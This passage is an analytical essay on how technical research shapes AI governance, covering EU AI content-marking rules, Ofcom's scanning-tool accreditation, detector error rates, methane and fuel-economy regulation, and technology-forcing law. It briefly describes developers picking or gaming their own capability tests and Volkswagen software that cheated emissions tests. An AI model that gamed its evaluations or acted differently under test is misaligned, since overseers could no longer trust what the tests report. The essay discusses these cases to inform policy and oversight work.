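# Whether Technical Research Can Shape the Governance of AI

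## The claim and the terms it uses

Under Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, companies whose systems generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. How much the duty achieves depends on whether the marks survive copying. One common kind is a signed record of origin attached to the file, which is lost when someone takes a screenshot. Another kind is embedded in the pixels and can survive a screenshot, though perhaps not a determined attempt to remove it. If no mark survived ordinary copying, people would still see unlabelled fakes even if every company obeyed the law.

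Marking AI-generated media also helps only if platforms detect the mark. For Indicator's March 2026 audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such material. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best and labelled 67% of what they received. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

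Many other rules for AI also work only if someone can limit who uses a model, inspect a system, or check what a developer says about it. The claim examined here is that researchers may therefore influence which policies governments and companies adopt by building the tools and methods for these tasks ("technical measures"), making them cheaper, or showing that they fail. "AI governance" means the processes and institutions through which people make, carry out and enforce decisions about AI.

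### Three strengths of the claim

In its weak version, the claim is that technical facts limit what rules can achieve. Hardly anyone would deny this in the abstract, but policies regularly fail to account for it. System prompts, for example, are standing instructions in ordinary language that a company gives a model before users type anything. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research and policy on these instructions, found that policy proposals often assume they give stable control over a model's behaviour, which the technical evidence does not consistently support. American export controls on chips met a different kind of limit. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) cites Nvidia's A800, a chip that complied with the controls of October 2022 but could still handle complex AI tasks. It was a top seller in China until the United States updated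 the controls a year later.

The middle version adds that research can change those limits, and so change which policies people choose. This claim has two steps, and the second does not follow from the first. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues for the first step. If the software that runs AI agents logs their decisions and enforces budgets on them, a regulator has natural points to inspect. If it hides what the agents do, oversight gets harder, and systems already in use may be hard to change later. The second step is a claim that the research changes decisions, such as when a legislature adopts a rule it would otherwise have dropped, because someone can now check compliance at an acceptable cost. Lawmakers may also give up on a measure after a researcher breaks it. But they can ignore the research in either case, so showing that a tool works or fails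 is not yet evidence for the middle version.

The strong version of the claim is that technical work is the main bottleneck in AI governance. *Building technology to drive AI governance*, an essay from Transluce, an organisation that builds tools for evaluating AI systems, comes close to this. It describes governance bottlenecks as "often fundamentally technical", because nobody can regulate what nobody can measure and good practices do not become standard until they are cheap. One of its examples is methane, which oil and gas operations leaked in huge amounts until infrared imaging made the leaks measurable from space. The EU then required satellite-verified standards for imported fossil fuels. The essay argues that voters and policymakers already want AI regulation, but that measurement infrastructure, cheap evaluation and well-specified policy options are in short supply. It hedges by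 saying the bottleneck is "not just" political will, which allows that political will is part of it. The essay is also a recruiting pitch to people with technical skills. An earlier post, *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (2022), made the more modest argument that enforceable rules need engineers to build the means of enforcement, and it expressly did not present this as the only or main work needed.

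Others see a different bottleneck. *A key bottleneck for effective AI governance* argues that the neglected problem is the lack of feedback between policymakers and technical researchers. Because policymakers have no way to direct research towards the solutions their policies need, that research may never happen. Brendan Quinn, who runs a standards body for the news industry, blamed the labelling failures only on platforms' lack of will. He told Indicator that they have the talent to implement the leading standard for signed metadata tomorrow.

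Each version of the claim presupposes the weaker ones, but a person can accept a weaker version and reject the stronger ones. Someone might accept that technical facts limit rules but think those limits change mainly with commercial investment, which researchers interested in policy barely affect. Someone else might accept that a new tool has occasionally changed a decision but deny that AI policy's main shortage is of tools. Settling the second dispute requires comparing that shortage with shortages of political will, money, legal authority and agreement between states, as well as collecting examples of successful tools.

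### What technical AI governance covers

Reuel and colleagues define technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI, and theirs is the field's most widely used definition. "Technical" here includes the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related fields. Economists, lawyers and political scientists also study AI governance, and technical AI governance is the part that falls to engineers and computer scientists. The closest parallel the paper offers is from finance, where firms use specialised technology to comply with financial rules and supervisors use it to monitor compliance.

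They distinguish three roles for such work. It can *identify* where governance intervention is needed by connecting a technical development to a social problem. For example, someone who tracks progress in AI video generation can predict the risk from video deepfakes more accurately and give lawmakers a reason to respond before they become widespread.

It can also *inform* a choice between policies. A government might require developers to register their models or only to disclose facts about them, and it might set rules in advance or punish harm afterwards. Which option works better can depend on technical details, and better models of how a harm comes about would help a government target it. Governments often lack such information. In the talk *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, Bucknall (2025), one of the paper's two lead authors, pointed to the Foundation Model Transparency Index,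 in which Stanford researchers score developers on what they report. The average score was 89% for the capabilities of their systems, 47% for risks, 31% for mitigations and 15% for impacts on the world. Bucknall noted that the last score may be low partly because developers do not know the impacts either, since good methods for assessing them do not exist.

The remaining role is to *enhance* the options by supplying the means to enforce a requirement, comply with it or reward compliance. The paper's example is testing with black-box access, where an outsider can query a model but cannot inspect its internals. If researchers could make such tests robust, third parties could audit models more thoroughly, and a safety requirement would be easier to enforce. Most of the disputed measures fall under this role, and the middle version of the claim depends on it most.

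Technical AI governance differs from making models safer. Training a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon is safety work, while devising a test that lets an outside auditor confirm the refusal is technical AI governance, even though the test doesn't make the model any safer. *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* counts work as technical governance if it helps mainly by improving the chances that a norm, law or agreement succeeds. Some projects serve both purposes. A model that resists malicious modification is safer, and it also gives governments another way to prevent misuse after release. Reuel and colleagues include such safety measures only where they support governance.

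They also warn against relying on technical fixes alone for problems that are partly about values, and they take no position on whether the policies behind their open problems are desirable. Many of the tools they list are hypothetical. The field is also young. In 2022 one expert estimated, as reported in *AI Governance Needs Technical Work*, that about 8 to 15 people were working on it full-time with large-scale risks in mind. By the summer of 2026 the field had its second research workshop at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, where *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) argued that the field had overlooked foreign policy.

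### Lessig's four constraints

The claim descends from an argument in internet law. In *The Law of the Horse*, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (1999) argued that whether governments can regulate behaviour online depends on how the network is designed, and that governments can push the people who write its code to change that design. He was responding to a belief, held by many people in the 1990s, that such regulation was impossible because users were anonymous and the network ran across every border. Lessig saw these as features of a particular design rather than fixed facts about the network.

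The reply rested on a general account of regulation, in which four things constrain what a person does: law, social norms, markets and architecture. Architecture here means the physical world as we find it, including everything people have built. *Code version 2.0* (Lessig, 2006) uses the example of a smoker. The law bars shops from selling cigarettes to anyone under eighteen and bans smoking on aircraft. Norms oblige the smoker to ask before lighting up in someone else's car, but not at a picnic. The market sets a price. The make-up of the cigarette also matters, since nicotine makes it hard to stop and a strong smell limits where one can smoke.

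Law and norms mostly punish people after the act, while prices and architecture constrain them during it. A locked door stops a burglar during the attempt, whereas the law punishes him later, if at all. Online, the architecture is code, meaning the software and hardware that make up the network. Code determines whether a site requires a password and whether a service allows encryption. Lessig argues that code regulates because it makes some conduct possible and other conduct impossible.

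Law can then work through the other three constraints instead of commanding people directly. To reduce smoking, a government can ban it, tax cigarettes, pay for advertisements against them or make manufacturers cut the nicotine. Lessig illustrates the last approach with car radio theft. A legislature could threaten thieves with life in prison, or manufacturers could lock each radio electronically to one car so that it stops working if removed. The lock may well prevent as many thefts at lower cost and without a barbaric sentence. Anyone drafting a law therefore has to think about design. Lessig quotes the legal scholar Polk Wagner on this point: "legal policy proposals unsupported by predictions of technological response are deeply incomplete."

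The claim about AI research builds on Lessig's central idea that people made the technical limits on the law and can remake them. But in his examples, the code usually constrains people by itself. In AI governance, the technique often supports a law, and a test or a detector constrains nobody until an authority acts on the result.

Lessig thought code could become a serious threat to liberty, and he objected that a government that regulates through design hides its responsibility for the outcome. Code can also weaken law, as file-sharing software weakened copyright. Mayer-Schonberger (2008) criticised the theory itself in *Demystifying Lessig*, arguing that by emphasising market choices, Lessig reduced social problems to isolated individual decisions and focused on outcomes at the expense of the process behind them. The objection matters for AI too, because the middle version of the claim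 is partly about the process by which an available tool becomes an adopted policy.

### From aim to enforcement

Several steps separate the aim behind a rule from its effect. Someone settles on an aim, a legislature or agency turns it into a requirement, companies find a way to comply, and an authority checks on them and punishes violations. Bucknall describes a "ladder of concreteness" that runs from aims and principles through regulation to technical standards, with each rung requiring more technical expertise. The EU's marking rule is one example.

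Its aim is roughly that people should be able to tell when AI made what they see or read. Technical questions already matter here because they affect whether the aim makes sense for a given kind of content. Bucknall recalls that watermarking, which hides a detectable signal in the content itself, was a huge topic in policy circles when nobody was sure a watermark could withstand deliberate attack. He also had a more basic doubt about what watermarking text would accomplish, since anyone can reword a paragraph.

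Research can also affect what a rule requires. Under the wording on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, companies must use marking methods that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", with allowance for cost and the state of the art. The legal duty therefore becomes more demanding as research improves the methods. Other rules use a number as a stand-in for the aim, such as a ceiling on the computation used to train a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cautions that such numbers may not fully capture an aim like preventing harmful capabilities. Choosing the number takes several rounds. In Bucknall's account, engineers propose which computation to count, policymakers see how many models the proposal would cover, and the engineers revise it.

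Companies need far more detail than the law contains in order to comply with it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary document from June 2026, provides much of that detail. The Commission's AI Office will review the code at least every two years because the techniques keep changing. Companies that follow it must attach digitally signed metadata and embed an imperceptible watermark, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026). However, the European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) found that no method of marking text can meet the demand for interoperability through engineering alone, because providers must also agree among themselves and with the regulators.

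National market surveillance authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement, and fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. To impose a fine, an authority has to show that a particular system produced unmarked output or that its marks fail too easily, which requires detectors, test procedures and people who can run them.

A rule can fail at any of these steps, and not always for technical reasons. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, includes worked diagnoses of rules that fail. In one, domestic cloud providers must report large training runs, but a developer rents computers abroad. The rule does not cover the foreign provider, so stricter enforcement at home would change nothing. In another, developers must pass tests for dangerous capabilities but run the tests themselves, so they can pick or game them. The remedy is an independent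 audit, which requires both legal authority and technical means. Where copies of a model are already circulating, limits on the developer's own service come too late, and only a control before release could have worked.

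## What makes a policy technically feasible

In September 2023 the British government was about to give Ofcom, the communications regulator, the power to make online services scan for child sexual abuse material. Signal and WhatsApp threatened to leave Britain unless ministers guaranteed that the services would not have to circumvent end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), Lord Parkinson, who was taking the Online Safety Bill through the House of Lords, replied that Ofcom could issue a notice only "where technically feasible" and where the technology had been accredited as accurate. Context's *UK's Online Safety Bill is nearly ready and not everyone is happy* presented this as an apparent retreat.

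Yet scanning was already possible, because an app can check a picture on the user's phone before encrypting and sending it, a method called client-side scanning. According to Tech Policy Press' *UK Online Safety Bill Enters Final Stages*, the minister seemed to accept only that no existing tool was both accurate enough and private enough. He had named accuracy as a separate condition, so it is hard to say what "technically feasible" added.

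People who call a measure feasible may mean that it is possible in principle, that it works in a test, that it works against someone trying to defeat it, that it is affordable at scale, that its side effects are acceptable, or that outsiders can check it is in place. A measure can easily meet some of these criteria and fail others.

### Six questions

Some demands are impossible to meet, even in principle. If a model's prose had exactly the same statistical patterns as human prose, no detector working from the text alone could tell the two apart. Other demands are too vague to assess. The EU's AI Act calls for training data with "appropriate statistical properties" to limit bias, but Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that engineers have no generally accepted definition of fairness to work from.

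A technical safeguard that works in ordinary tests may still fail against someone trying to defeat it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) call a marking method reliable if it distinguishes AI-generated content "in nominal conditions", and robust if it still does so after common alterations and deliberate attacks. The same distinction applies to privacy protections. A language model may answer thousands of ordinary questions without revealing personal data from its training set, then reveal some in response to a carefully built prompt. In 2024 Reuel and colleagues knew of no robust defence against this. Attackers also change their methods over time, and Britain's National Crime Agency told Ofcom that scanning tools must adapt as offenders do so. Testing a tool on a fixed set of images cannot establish that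 it will adapt.

A measure that works can still be too expensive to use at scale. To decide which scanning tools were accurate enough, Ofcom considered auditing the developers' own evidence and running every tool on the same data itself. Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), by the consultancy PUBLIC, estimates that audits alone would cost between £233,000 and £1.8 million in the first year, and that adding independent tests would raise the total to between £1.2 million and £9.3 million. The tests would also require a secure store of illegal images, which few organisations may lawfully handle. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Ofcom backed audits and rejected mandatory independent testing for now, citing legal, technical and cost concerns.

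A tool can be accurate and cheap but still cause other harm. Many scanners compare pictures with a list of hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of known abuse images. The Internet Society and the Open Rights Group, among others, warned that attackers might reconstruct images from the hashes. Ofcom replied in *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) that accreditation does not assess the risks a tool poses in a particular setting, such as an encrypted service. It would weigh those risks when deciding whether to order a particular company to use the tool. A tool can therefore be accredited for its accuracy before anyone has decided whether its side effects are acceptable.

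Finally, a company can comply with a rule without anyone else being able to confirm it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, told developers to report large training runs to the government. Companies could easily do so, but Reuel and colleagues noted that the government had no way to verify whether someone was training a large model. A developer could therefore have left a run unreported with little risk of being caught.

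A measure could pass all six tests and still be politically infeasible, if those with the power to adopt and keep it would not do so. Platforms' poor labelling is an example if Brendan Quinn is right that they have the talent to do better and lack only the will. The reverse happened with the scanning power, which Parliament passed even though the minister seemed to concede that no adequate tool existed. The power came into force in January 2024, but in May 2026 Ofcom was still advising on the accuracy standards that must exist before it can order anyone to use a tool.

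A policy's feasibility is also separate from its desirability. Chinese rules from 2021 require recommendation algorithms to promote "mainstream values" and "actively transmit positive energy". Better techniques for steering recommendations would make those rules more feasible, which anyone who objects to state control of speech would consider a change for the worse. Whether to count cost as part of technical feasibility is a matter of taste. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) treats economic viability as separate from technical feasibility and from legal and ethical legitimacy. But a rule that covers every upload to a platform works only if each check is cheap, so a regulator can hardly judge the technique without considering its cost.

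### Feasible for what

Even a precise answer to all six questions holds only for a particular use. Suppose a platform has a detector that catches 95% of AI-made items and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In the terms Ofcom uses for scanning tools, its true positive rate is 95% and its true negative rate is 99%. How far anyone can trust a flag also depends on how common AI-made items are. If they make up a share *p* of everything on the platform, the proportion of flags that are correct is 0.95*p* ÷ (0.95*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)). For 10,000 items, the average results are:

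| Share that is AI-made | AI-made items flagged | Other items flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 50 | 99% |
| 5% | 475 | 95 | 83% |
| 0.5% | 47.5 | 99.5 | 32% |

Every row assumes the same detector. When AI-made items are rare, the 1% of human-made items that it wrongly flags outnumber the AI-made items that it correctly flags, even though it catches nearly all of them.

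With 83% of flags correct, the platform could reasonably attach a soft label such as "possibly AI-generated". About one label in six would be wrong, but a wrong label does limited harm if the uploader can contest it. Automatic removal would delete 95 genuine items, so a person should review the 570 flagged items first. Fining uploaders based on a flag alone would be indefensible, since about one in six would have done nothing wrong.

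If only 32% of flags are correct, even the soft label fails, because two in three labels would be false and readers would learn to ignore them. The flags would still help a reviewer, who could find nearly all the AI-made items by checking 147 items instead of 10,000. For 99% of flags to be correct when so few items are AI-made, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about 1 genuine item in 20,000 instead of 1 in 100. Engineers cannot settle whether 99% is good enough for a fine, because that depends on how many innocent people it is acceptable to penalize.

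Fining the company behind the image generator would require different evidence. An inspector could make 1,000 images with the company's own tool. All of them would be AI-made, so there could be no false flags, and only the detector's miss rate would matter. This detector misses 5% of AI-made images, so if 50 of the 1,000 went undetected, the inspector could not tell whether the company had failed to mark them.

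The table also shows how a vendor can mislead a regulator with accurate numbers. When half the items in a test set are AI-made, 99% of this detector's flags are correct, but on a platform where such items are rare, two in three of its flags are wrong. Ofcom expects scanning tools to process mostly innocent material and wrote that an independent test would ideally reflect this. The National Crime Agency wanted explicit ratios of innocent to illegal content in test data, but Ofcom's advice does not require them.

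### How law writes feasibility into duties

Legislators seldom know what engineers will be able to do by the time a law applies, so they often tie a duty to a general standard and leave others to interpret it. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires AI-generated content to be marked, but only "as far as this is technically feasible" in light of "the generally acknowledged state of the art". Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The EU's Digital Services Act sets a looser standard. According to the European Commission's summary, the largest platforms must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective measures" against systemic risks such as disinformation.

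Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom issue a scanning notice if it considers the notice "necessary and proportionate", a broader test than the minister's standard of "technically feasible". The scanning tool must meet "minimum standards of accuracy". Ofcom can also order a provider to use "best endeavours to develop or source" suitable technology.

These phrases place different demands on companies. The Commission reads "technically feasible" as covering what companies can implement with currently available technology, so they need not use a solution that nobody has developed or put on the market. It also says that the state of the art does not necessarily include research at an experimental stage. A paper describing a better watermark therefore does not change any company's legal duty until the method becomes accepted good practice. The companies best placed to bring the method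 to market have some control over when that happens, and they may prefer to wait. "Best endeavours to develop" leaves less room for waiting, because Ofcom can require work on a tool that does not exist yet. That brings it closer to a technology-forcing rule, which demands more than current technology can deliver in order to make industry develop better technology.

EU and British law also differ on whether a provider's own resources matter. The Commission treats technical feasibility as an objective standard that does not depend on an individual provider's resources, so a start-up cannot argue that a measure is infeasible because it has too few engineers. *OFCOM's powers and duties in relation to regulated services*, the part of the British Act on notices, requires the regulator to consider "the size and capacity of the provider" and "the state of development of technology" when it sets deadlines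 for developing a tool.

In the EU, the provider first judges what "technically feasible" means in a given case, and national market surveillance authorities or the Commission's AI Office can challenge that judgement. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Until it does, much depends on the voluntary code of practice on marking. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) reports that the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have judged the code adequate for showing compliance. The Commission expects companies outside the code to explain how they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's. In practice, the people who drafted the code have therefore settled much of what "technically feasible" means.

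In Britain the Secretary of State approves the accuracy standards on Ofcom's advice. Ofcom or a body it appoints then accredits tools, and Ofcom decides whether to issue each notice, which the provider can appeal. A politician therefore has the final say on how accurate a tool must be. That is defensible, since the choice means weighing missed abuse against false accusations.

### Readiness scales

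Engineers often grade technology by how close it is to use. The best-known scale is NASA's, which has nine technology readiness levels. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles, and at level 4, components work together in a laboratory. At level 6, a prototype works in a realistic environment, and at level 9, the finished system has worked in operation. Funders and defence ministries have adopted versions of the scale. Analysts have also rated proposed features for AI chips by how close they are to deployment.

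Such a scale would help a legislator who hears only that a tool "exists". In 2024, for example, one idea for discouraging the theft or misuse of models was to watermark a model so that a leaked copy could be traced. Another was to build models that become useless if someone tries to repurpose them. Reuel and colleagues described both ideas as underexplored and not ready for production. Legislators who wanted a law to rely on either one would have had to wait for it to be developed or fund the work.

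But readiness levels come from spaceflight, where equipment must survive a harsh environment but not an opponent looking for weaknesses. A high level doesn't show that a measure will withstand an opponent, that its side effects are tolerable or that an outsider can check it. Readiness can also fall. A widely used watermark becomes much less useful once someone publishes a program that removes it. The consultancy PUBLIC raised a similar problem with scanning tools in its study for Ofcom. It questioned whether the proposed four-year accreditation was too long, given how fast tools change and how their performance can decline. It suggested tying accreditation to a particular version, so that a significantly updated product would have to qualify again.

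### Who gets to call a measure infeasible

The companies a rule would bind usually know the most about what they can do, and they have a reason to understate it, because when a duty extends "as far as this is technically feasible", admitting that something is feasible creates an obligation. Industry also plays a large part in writing the technical standards that record the state of the art. Reuel and colleagues warn that industry's role matters little when everyone wants the same thing, such as devices that work together, but invites capture when the standards determine what the law requires of developers.

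Vendors of compliance tools have the opposite incentive. Potential applicants told PUBLIC that they would seek accreditation only if it brought commercial benefits such as credibility and an advantage in procurement. One company, Cyacomb, argued that Ofcom might accredit hash matching as a general method instead of each product that uses it. Ofcom refused, partly because accreditation is meant to show that a particular product's developer has taken steps to ensure its accuracy. A company with an interest in the outcome can still be right, as when Google said that accuracy figures specific to British users could be hard to supply and Ofcom agreed that it did not need them.

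A regulator or court can bring in experts with no stake in the answer. Ofcom must obtain a report from a "skilled person" before it issues a scanning notice, and a French court appointed a panel in 2000 when Yahoo said it could not keep French users away from Nazi memorabilia. But people who understand the systems and do not depend on the industry are hard to find. Reuel and colleagues cite American data showing that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into government and over 65% went into the private sector. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software was involved in two fatal crashes. Engineers at the US aviation regulator had not fully understood the software, and it escaped closer scrutiny because it was mistakenly rated low-risk.

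Trials are more convincing if the vendor does not run them. Ofcom acknowledged that even if it specified the test data, it could not easily tell whether vendors had tested honestly or had processed the results to look better. An independent tester could solve this by running the tool on data the vendor has never seen, which is roughly what Ofcom turned down. The main obstacles to such testing are much smaller for AI-generated pictures, because most test images are legal and cheap to make. A single reporter could run Indicator's labelling audit. Publishing the method and results of such trials lets companies dispute the findings and others repeat the tests.

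What companies already do for profit is also evidence of what is feasible. Large video platforms compare uploads with libraries of copyrighted music so that rights holders can claim the advertising revenue, so it is hard for these platforms to argue that matching uploads against a database is impossible at their scale. Under the Commission's objective reading of feasibility, a regulator could also point to a competitor's practice. However, an error rate that is acceptable in a commercial system may be too high when a legal penalty depends on the result. An advertiser, for example, loses almost nothing by showing an advert to the wrong person. If no company uses a measure, that is weak evidence that it is infeasible, since companies seldom build what neither customers nor the law require.

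## The argument that technical research widens the choice of policies

People who expect research to influence AI policy are betting that they can change what is feasible on purpose. Their argument has four premises:

1. Governments adopt a rule, and keep it, only if companies can comply and authorities can enforce it at a tolerable cost.
2. Whether that is possible depends partly on the available techniques.
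3. Researchers who set out to improve those techniques can do so in time.
4. Decision-makers respond when a technique improves or turns out not to work.

Baker made an early version of this argument about AI in *AI Governance Needs Technical Work*. A rule needs a means of enforcement that the people deciding on the rule find acceptable. Baker expected them to balk at enforcement that was extremely expensive or that exposed commercial, military or personal secrets. In 2022 Baker knew of no acceptable way to tell whether a developer was training an unsafe system in a distant data centre. The post compares this task with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses a broad range of equipment to check that countries comply with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

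Better monitoring technology can also make narrower rules possible. Baker imagined a device on a data centre's network switches that would identify unusually large training runs. A government could then regulate only those runs, which Baker thought would be much easier politically than regulating all uses of computing power. On this view, technical work affects which policies are politically feasible, as well as how well governments can enforce those they have already chosen.

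In *Building technology to drive AI governance* (February 2026), Jacob Steinhardt argued from history that technology has repeatedly driven governance in climate policy, food safety and the response to COVID-19, by measuring what people could not see and by making good behaviour cheap. Steinhardt founded and runs Transluce, according to the MATS profile page *Jacob Steinhardt*, so he has a stake in the argument and his cases need checking. He gets an important part of the methane case wrong.

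### Laws that nobody can enforce

Legislatures do pass laws without the means to enforce them, as the British Parliament did with Ofcom's scanning power. Such a law lets politicians show that they take a problem seriously, and companies may put up with it because they don't have to do anything yet. It can also become useful later, since the regulator will already have the legal authority when a tool for enforcing it is developed.

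The premise is more plausible if it is about whether a rule survives once it starts to cost someone money. In June 2024 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2024/1787* (2024), a law on methane, a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from wells, pipelines and mines. From January 2027, importers of oil, gas and coal would have to show that fuel bought under new contracts came from producers whose monitoring, reporting and verification of emissions matched the EU's own. Importers worried that they would not find enough such fuel. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *EU Methane Regulation* (2026) reports that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz and other disruptions in the Persian Gulf since February 2026 had already strained energy supplies.

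The European Commission first offered to let governments suspend fines under the EU's methane rules for three years, then proposed delaying the rules by one year. On 19 November 2026, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal, which the Council of the EU announced in *Methane regulation* (2026). The deal moves the start of the rules to January 2029 to give exporting countries, member states and companies more time to prepare, according to The Brussels Times' *EU delays methane rules for fossil fuel imports, citing energy-market pressures*.

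UA.News' *EU delays methane requirements for oil and gas importers by two years*, a summary of reporting by Politico, describes two studies that disagreed about how costly compliance would be. One, by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie and presented by an association of oil and gas producers, found that up to 87% of the EU's oil imports and 43% of its gas imports risked breaking the rules. The other, by the consultancy Rystad and funded by the Environmental Defense Fund, found that there would be more than enough compliant fuel. The Commission rejected the Wood Mackenzie assessment and thought that member states had been slow to prepare. Negotiators postponed the rules before anyone could see which forecast was right. Governments therefore respond to the cost they expect, so a researcher who lowers the true cost still has to convince them that it is lower, while people with an interest in a high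 estimate argue otherwise.

### Four ways research can change the options

Technical research can measure things nobody could observe before, make compliance cheaper, remove a trade-off between two aims, or show that a policy option will not work.

Steinhardt's leading example of measurement is methane. He says imaging from space led the EU to require "satellite-verified standards" for imported fuel. The regulation does not require satellite verification. An importer can comply if the producer measures emissions both at individual sources and across whole sites, and an independent verifier checks the results. An importer can also rely on the exporting country's own law, if the Commission has recognised it as equivalent. Satellites appear in a separate article, which told the Commission to set up a public monitoring tool by August 2026, two years after the law took effect. When the Commission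 detects a very large leak, it must notify the country responsible and ask what is being done about it.

The law's preamble suggests that lawmakers acted partly because measurements were missing, which is nearly the opposite of the essay's story. It says that accurate data on methane emissions outside the EU were scarce and gives this as one reason to make importers supply information.

American fuel-economy standards fit the essay's argument better. In December 1975 Congress required each manufacturer's new cars to average 18 miles per gallon in model year 1978, and 27.5 by 1985. Regulators can enforce an average like that only if every car faces the same test. They use a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place in a laboratory, to run each model through the same sequence of speeds. But regulators were already testing exhaust emissions on dynamometers before 1975,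 and they could calculate fuel use from the carbon in the exhaust. The dynamometer made a numerical standard workable, but Congress adopted one when it did because of the oil embargo of 1973.

The essay's example of falling costs is pasteurisation, which supports the argument best. Louis Pasteur developed the method, which kills germs by gentle heating, in the 1860s. In 1893 the merchant Nathan Straus began opening depots in New York that sold subsidised pasteurised milk to poor families, and he publicised the lower death rates among children who drank it. In 1908 Chicago became the first large American city to require pasteurisation. By then the depots had shown that it could work at scale. Cost was not the only factor, however. Straus also supplied evidence, and many doctors and dairy farmers resisted pasteurisation because they preferred inspected raw milk. The essay also credits mandatory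 pasteurisation with reducing typhoid, but cities were cleaning up their water supplies in the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the decline came from safer milk.

Steinhardt hopes that tests of AI agents will become cheap in the same way. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, often spends person-months on a single set of tests, because people must attempt the tasks for comparison and then work out why the agents succeed or fail. If this became cheap, a regulator could require more developers to test, and some would do so voluntarily. Wind and solar power cut emissions largely because they became cheap enough for buyers to choose them on price. When research lowers costs that far, it can achieve a policy's aim without legislators acting.

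Research removes a trade-off when a new technique serves two aims that used to conflict. Steinhardt's example is the electric car, which offers convenient transport with lower emissions. His example for AI is audit tools that would let outsiders inspect a model without learning the company's secrets. Removing a trade-off may help a policy more than a modest saving would, because opponents lose an objection that had some merit.

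The essay gives no example of research that rules an option out, but the dynamometer provides one. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements taken with portable instruments from diesel cars on ordinary roads. Some of the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. The following year Volkswagen admitted that its software detected the laboratory test and reduced emissions only while the test was running. The EU had begun preparing on-road tests before the scandal, and required them for new models from 2017. A commenter on Steinhardt's essay warned that measuring AI could similarly create the appearance of accountability without the substance.

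Security researchers also found flaws in the Clipper chip, a 1990s American scheme for government access to encrypted calls. Findings like these leave legislators with fewer options but make them less likely to choose one that fails.

### Rules about the technology and rules about its use

Some critics think that rules should seldom depend on the technical properties of AI. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulators should normally target what people do with a system and what happens as a result. The same general-purpose model can write children's stories, screen job applicants and draft legal documents. These uses raise different concerns, and different laws already cover them. They mostly share technical properties, such as the size of the model or the amount of computation used to train it. Regulators like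 such properties because they are easy to define and measure, but they are often poor indicators of harm. For example, a limit based on computation can cover a harmless climate model but miss a misinformation bot that took little computation to train.

Companies can also redesign a product to escape a technical definition. EU law on genetically modified crops targeted those altered by recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers turned instead to chemicals and radiation, which cause random genetic changes that can also produce commercially desirable traits. Wang and colleagues point out that the resulting crops may carry comparable or greater risks.

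A problem for the argument is that research can make the wrong thing easy to regulate. If engineers perfect a method of counting computation while nobody knows how to measure the harm that matters, legislators may settle for a rule about computation. Research would then have widened the choice of policies but made the outcome worse.

But rules about how AI is used also need technical methods. A law against discrimination in hiring applies whether a person or a model rejects the applicant, yet someone must find out whether the model discriminates. Wang and colleagues think this is manageable for a system built for one task, since an evaluator can compare its outputs with known outcomes. It is much harder for a general-purpose model, whose behaviour can change with each adaptation and prompt. A regulator who follows their advice would therefore need methods for testing a model together with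 its application, perhaps more than it would need methods for testing the model alone.

They also accept technical thresholds if a rule about uses is demonstrably impractical, if the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the benefits outweigh the harms. They have in mind catastrophic or irreversible damage, where a penalty afterwards would come too late. They therefore disagree with advocates of technical governance mainly about which measurements researchers should work on and how often the law should rely on them.

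### When the law comes before the technique

The premise that research can change techniques in time suggests that researchers build a tool and legislators then use it. Under a technology-forcing rule, legislators act before the tool exists. The best-known example is the American law that led carmakers to install catalytic converters.

President Nixon signed the Clean Air Act of 1970 on December 31. It required 1975 model cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel) than the 1970 standards allowed. 1976 models had to emit 90% less nitrogen oxides than 1971 models actually did. Congress based these limits on what it thought was needed to protect public health, and no manufacturer had a production car that could meet them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the limits for one year if manufacturers had tried in good faith to meet them and effective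 technology was still unavailable.

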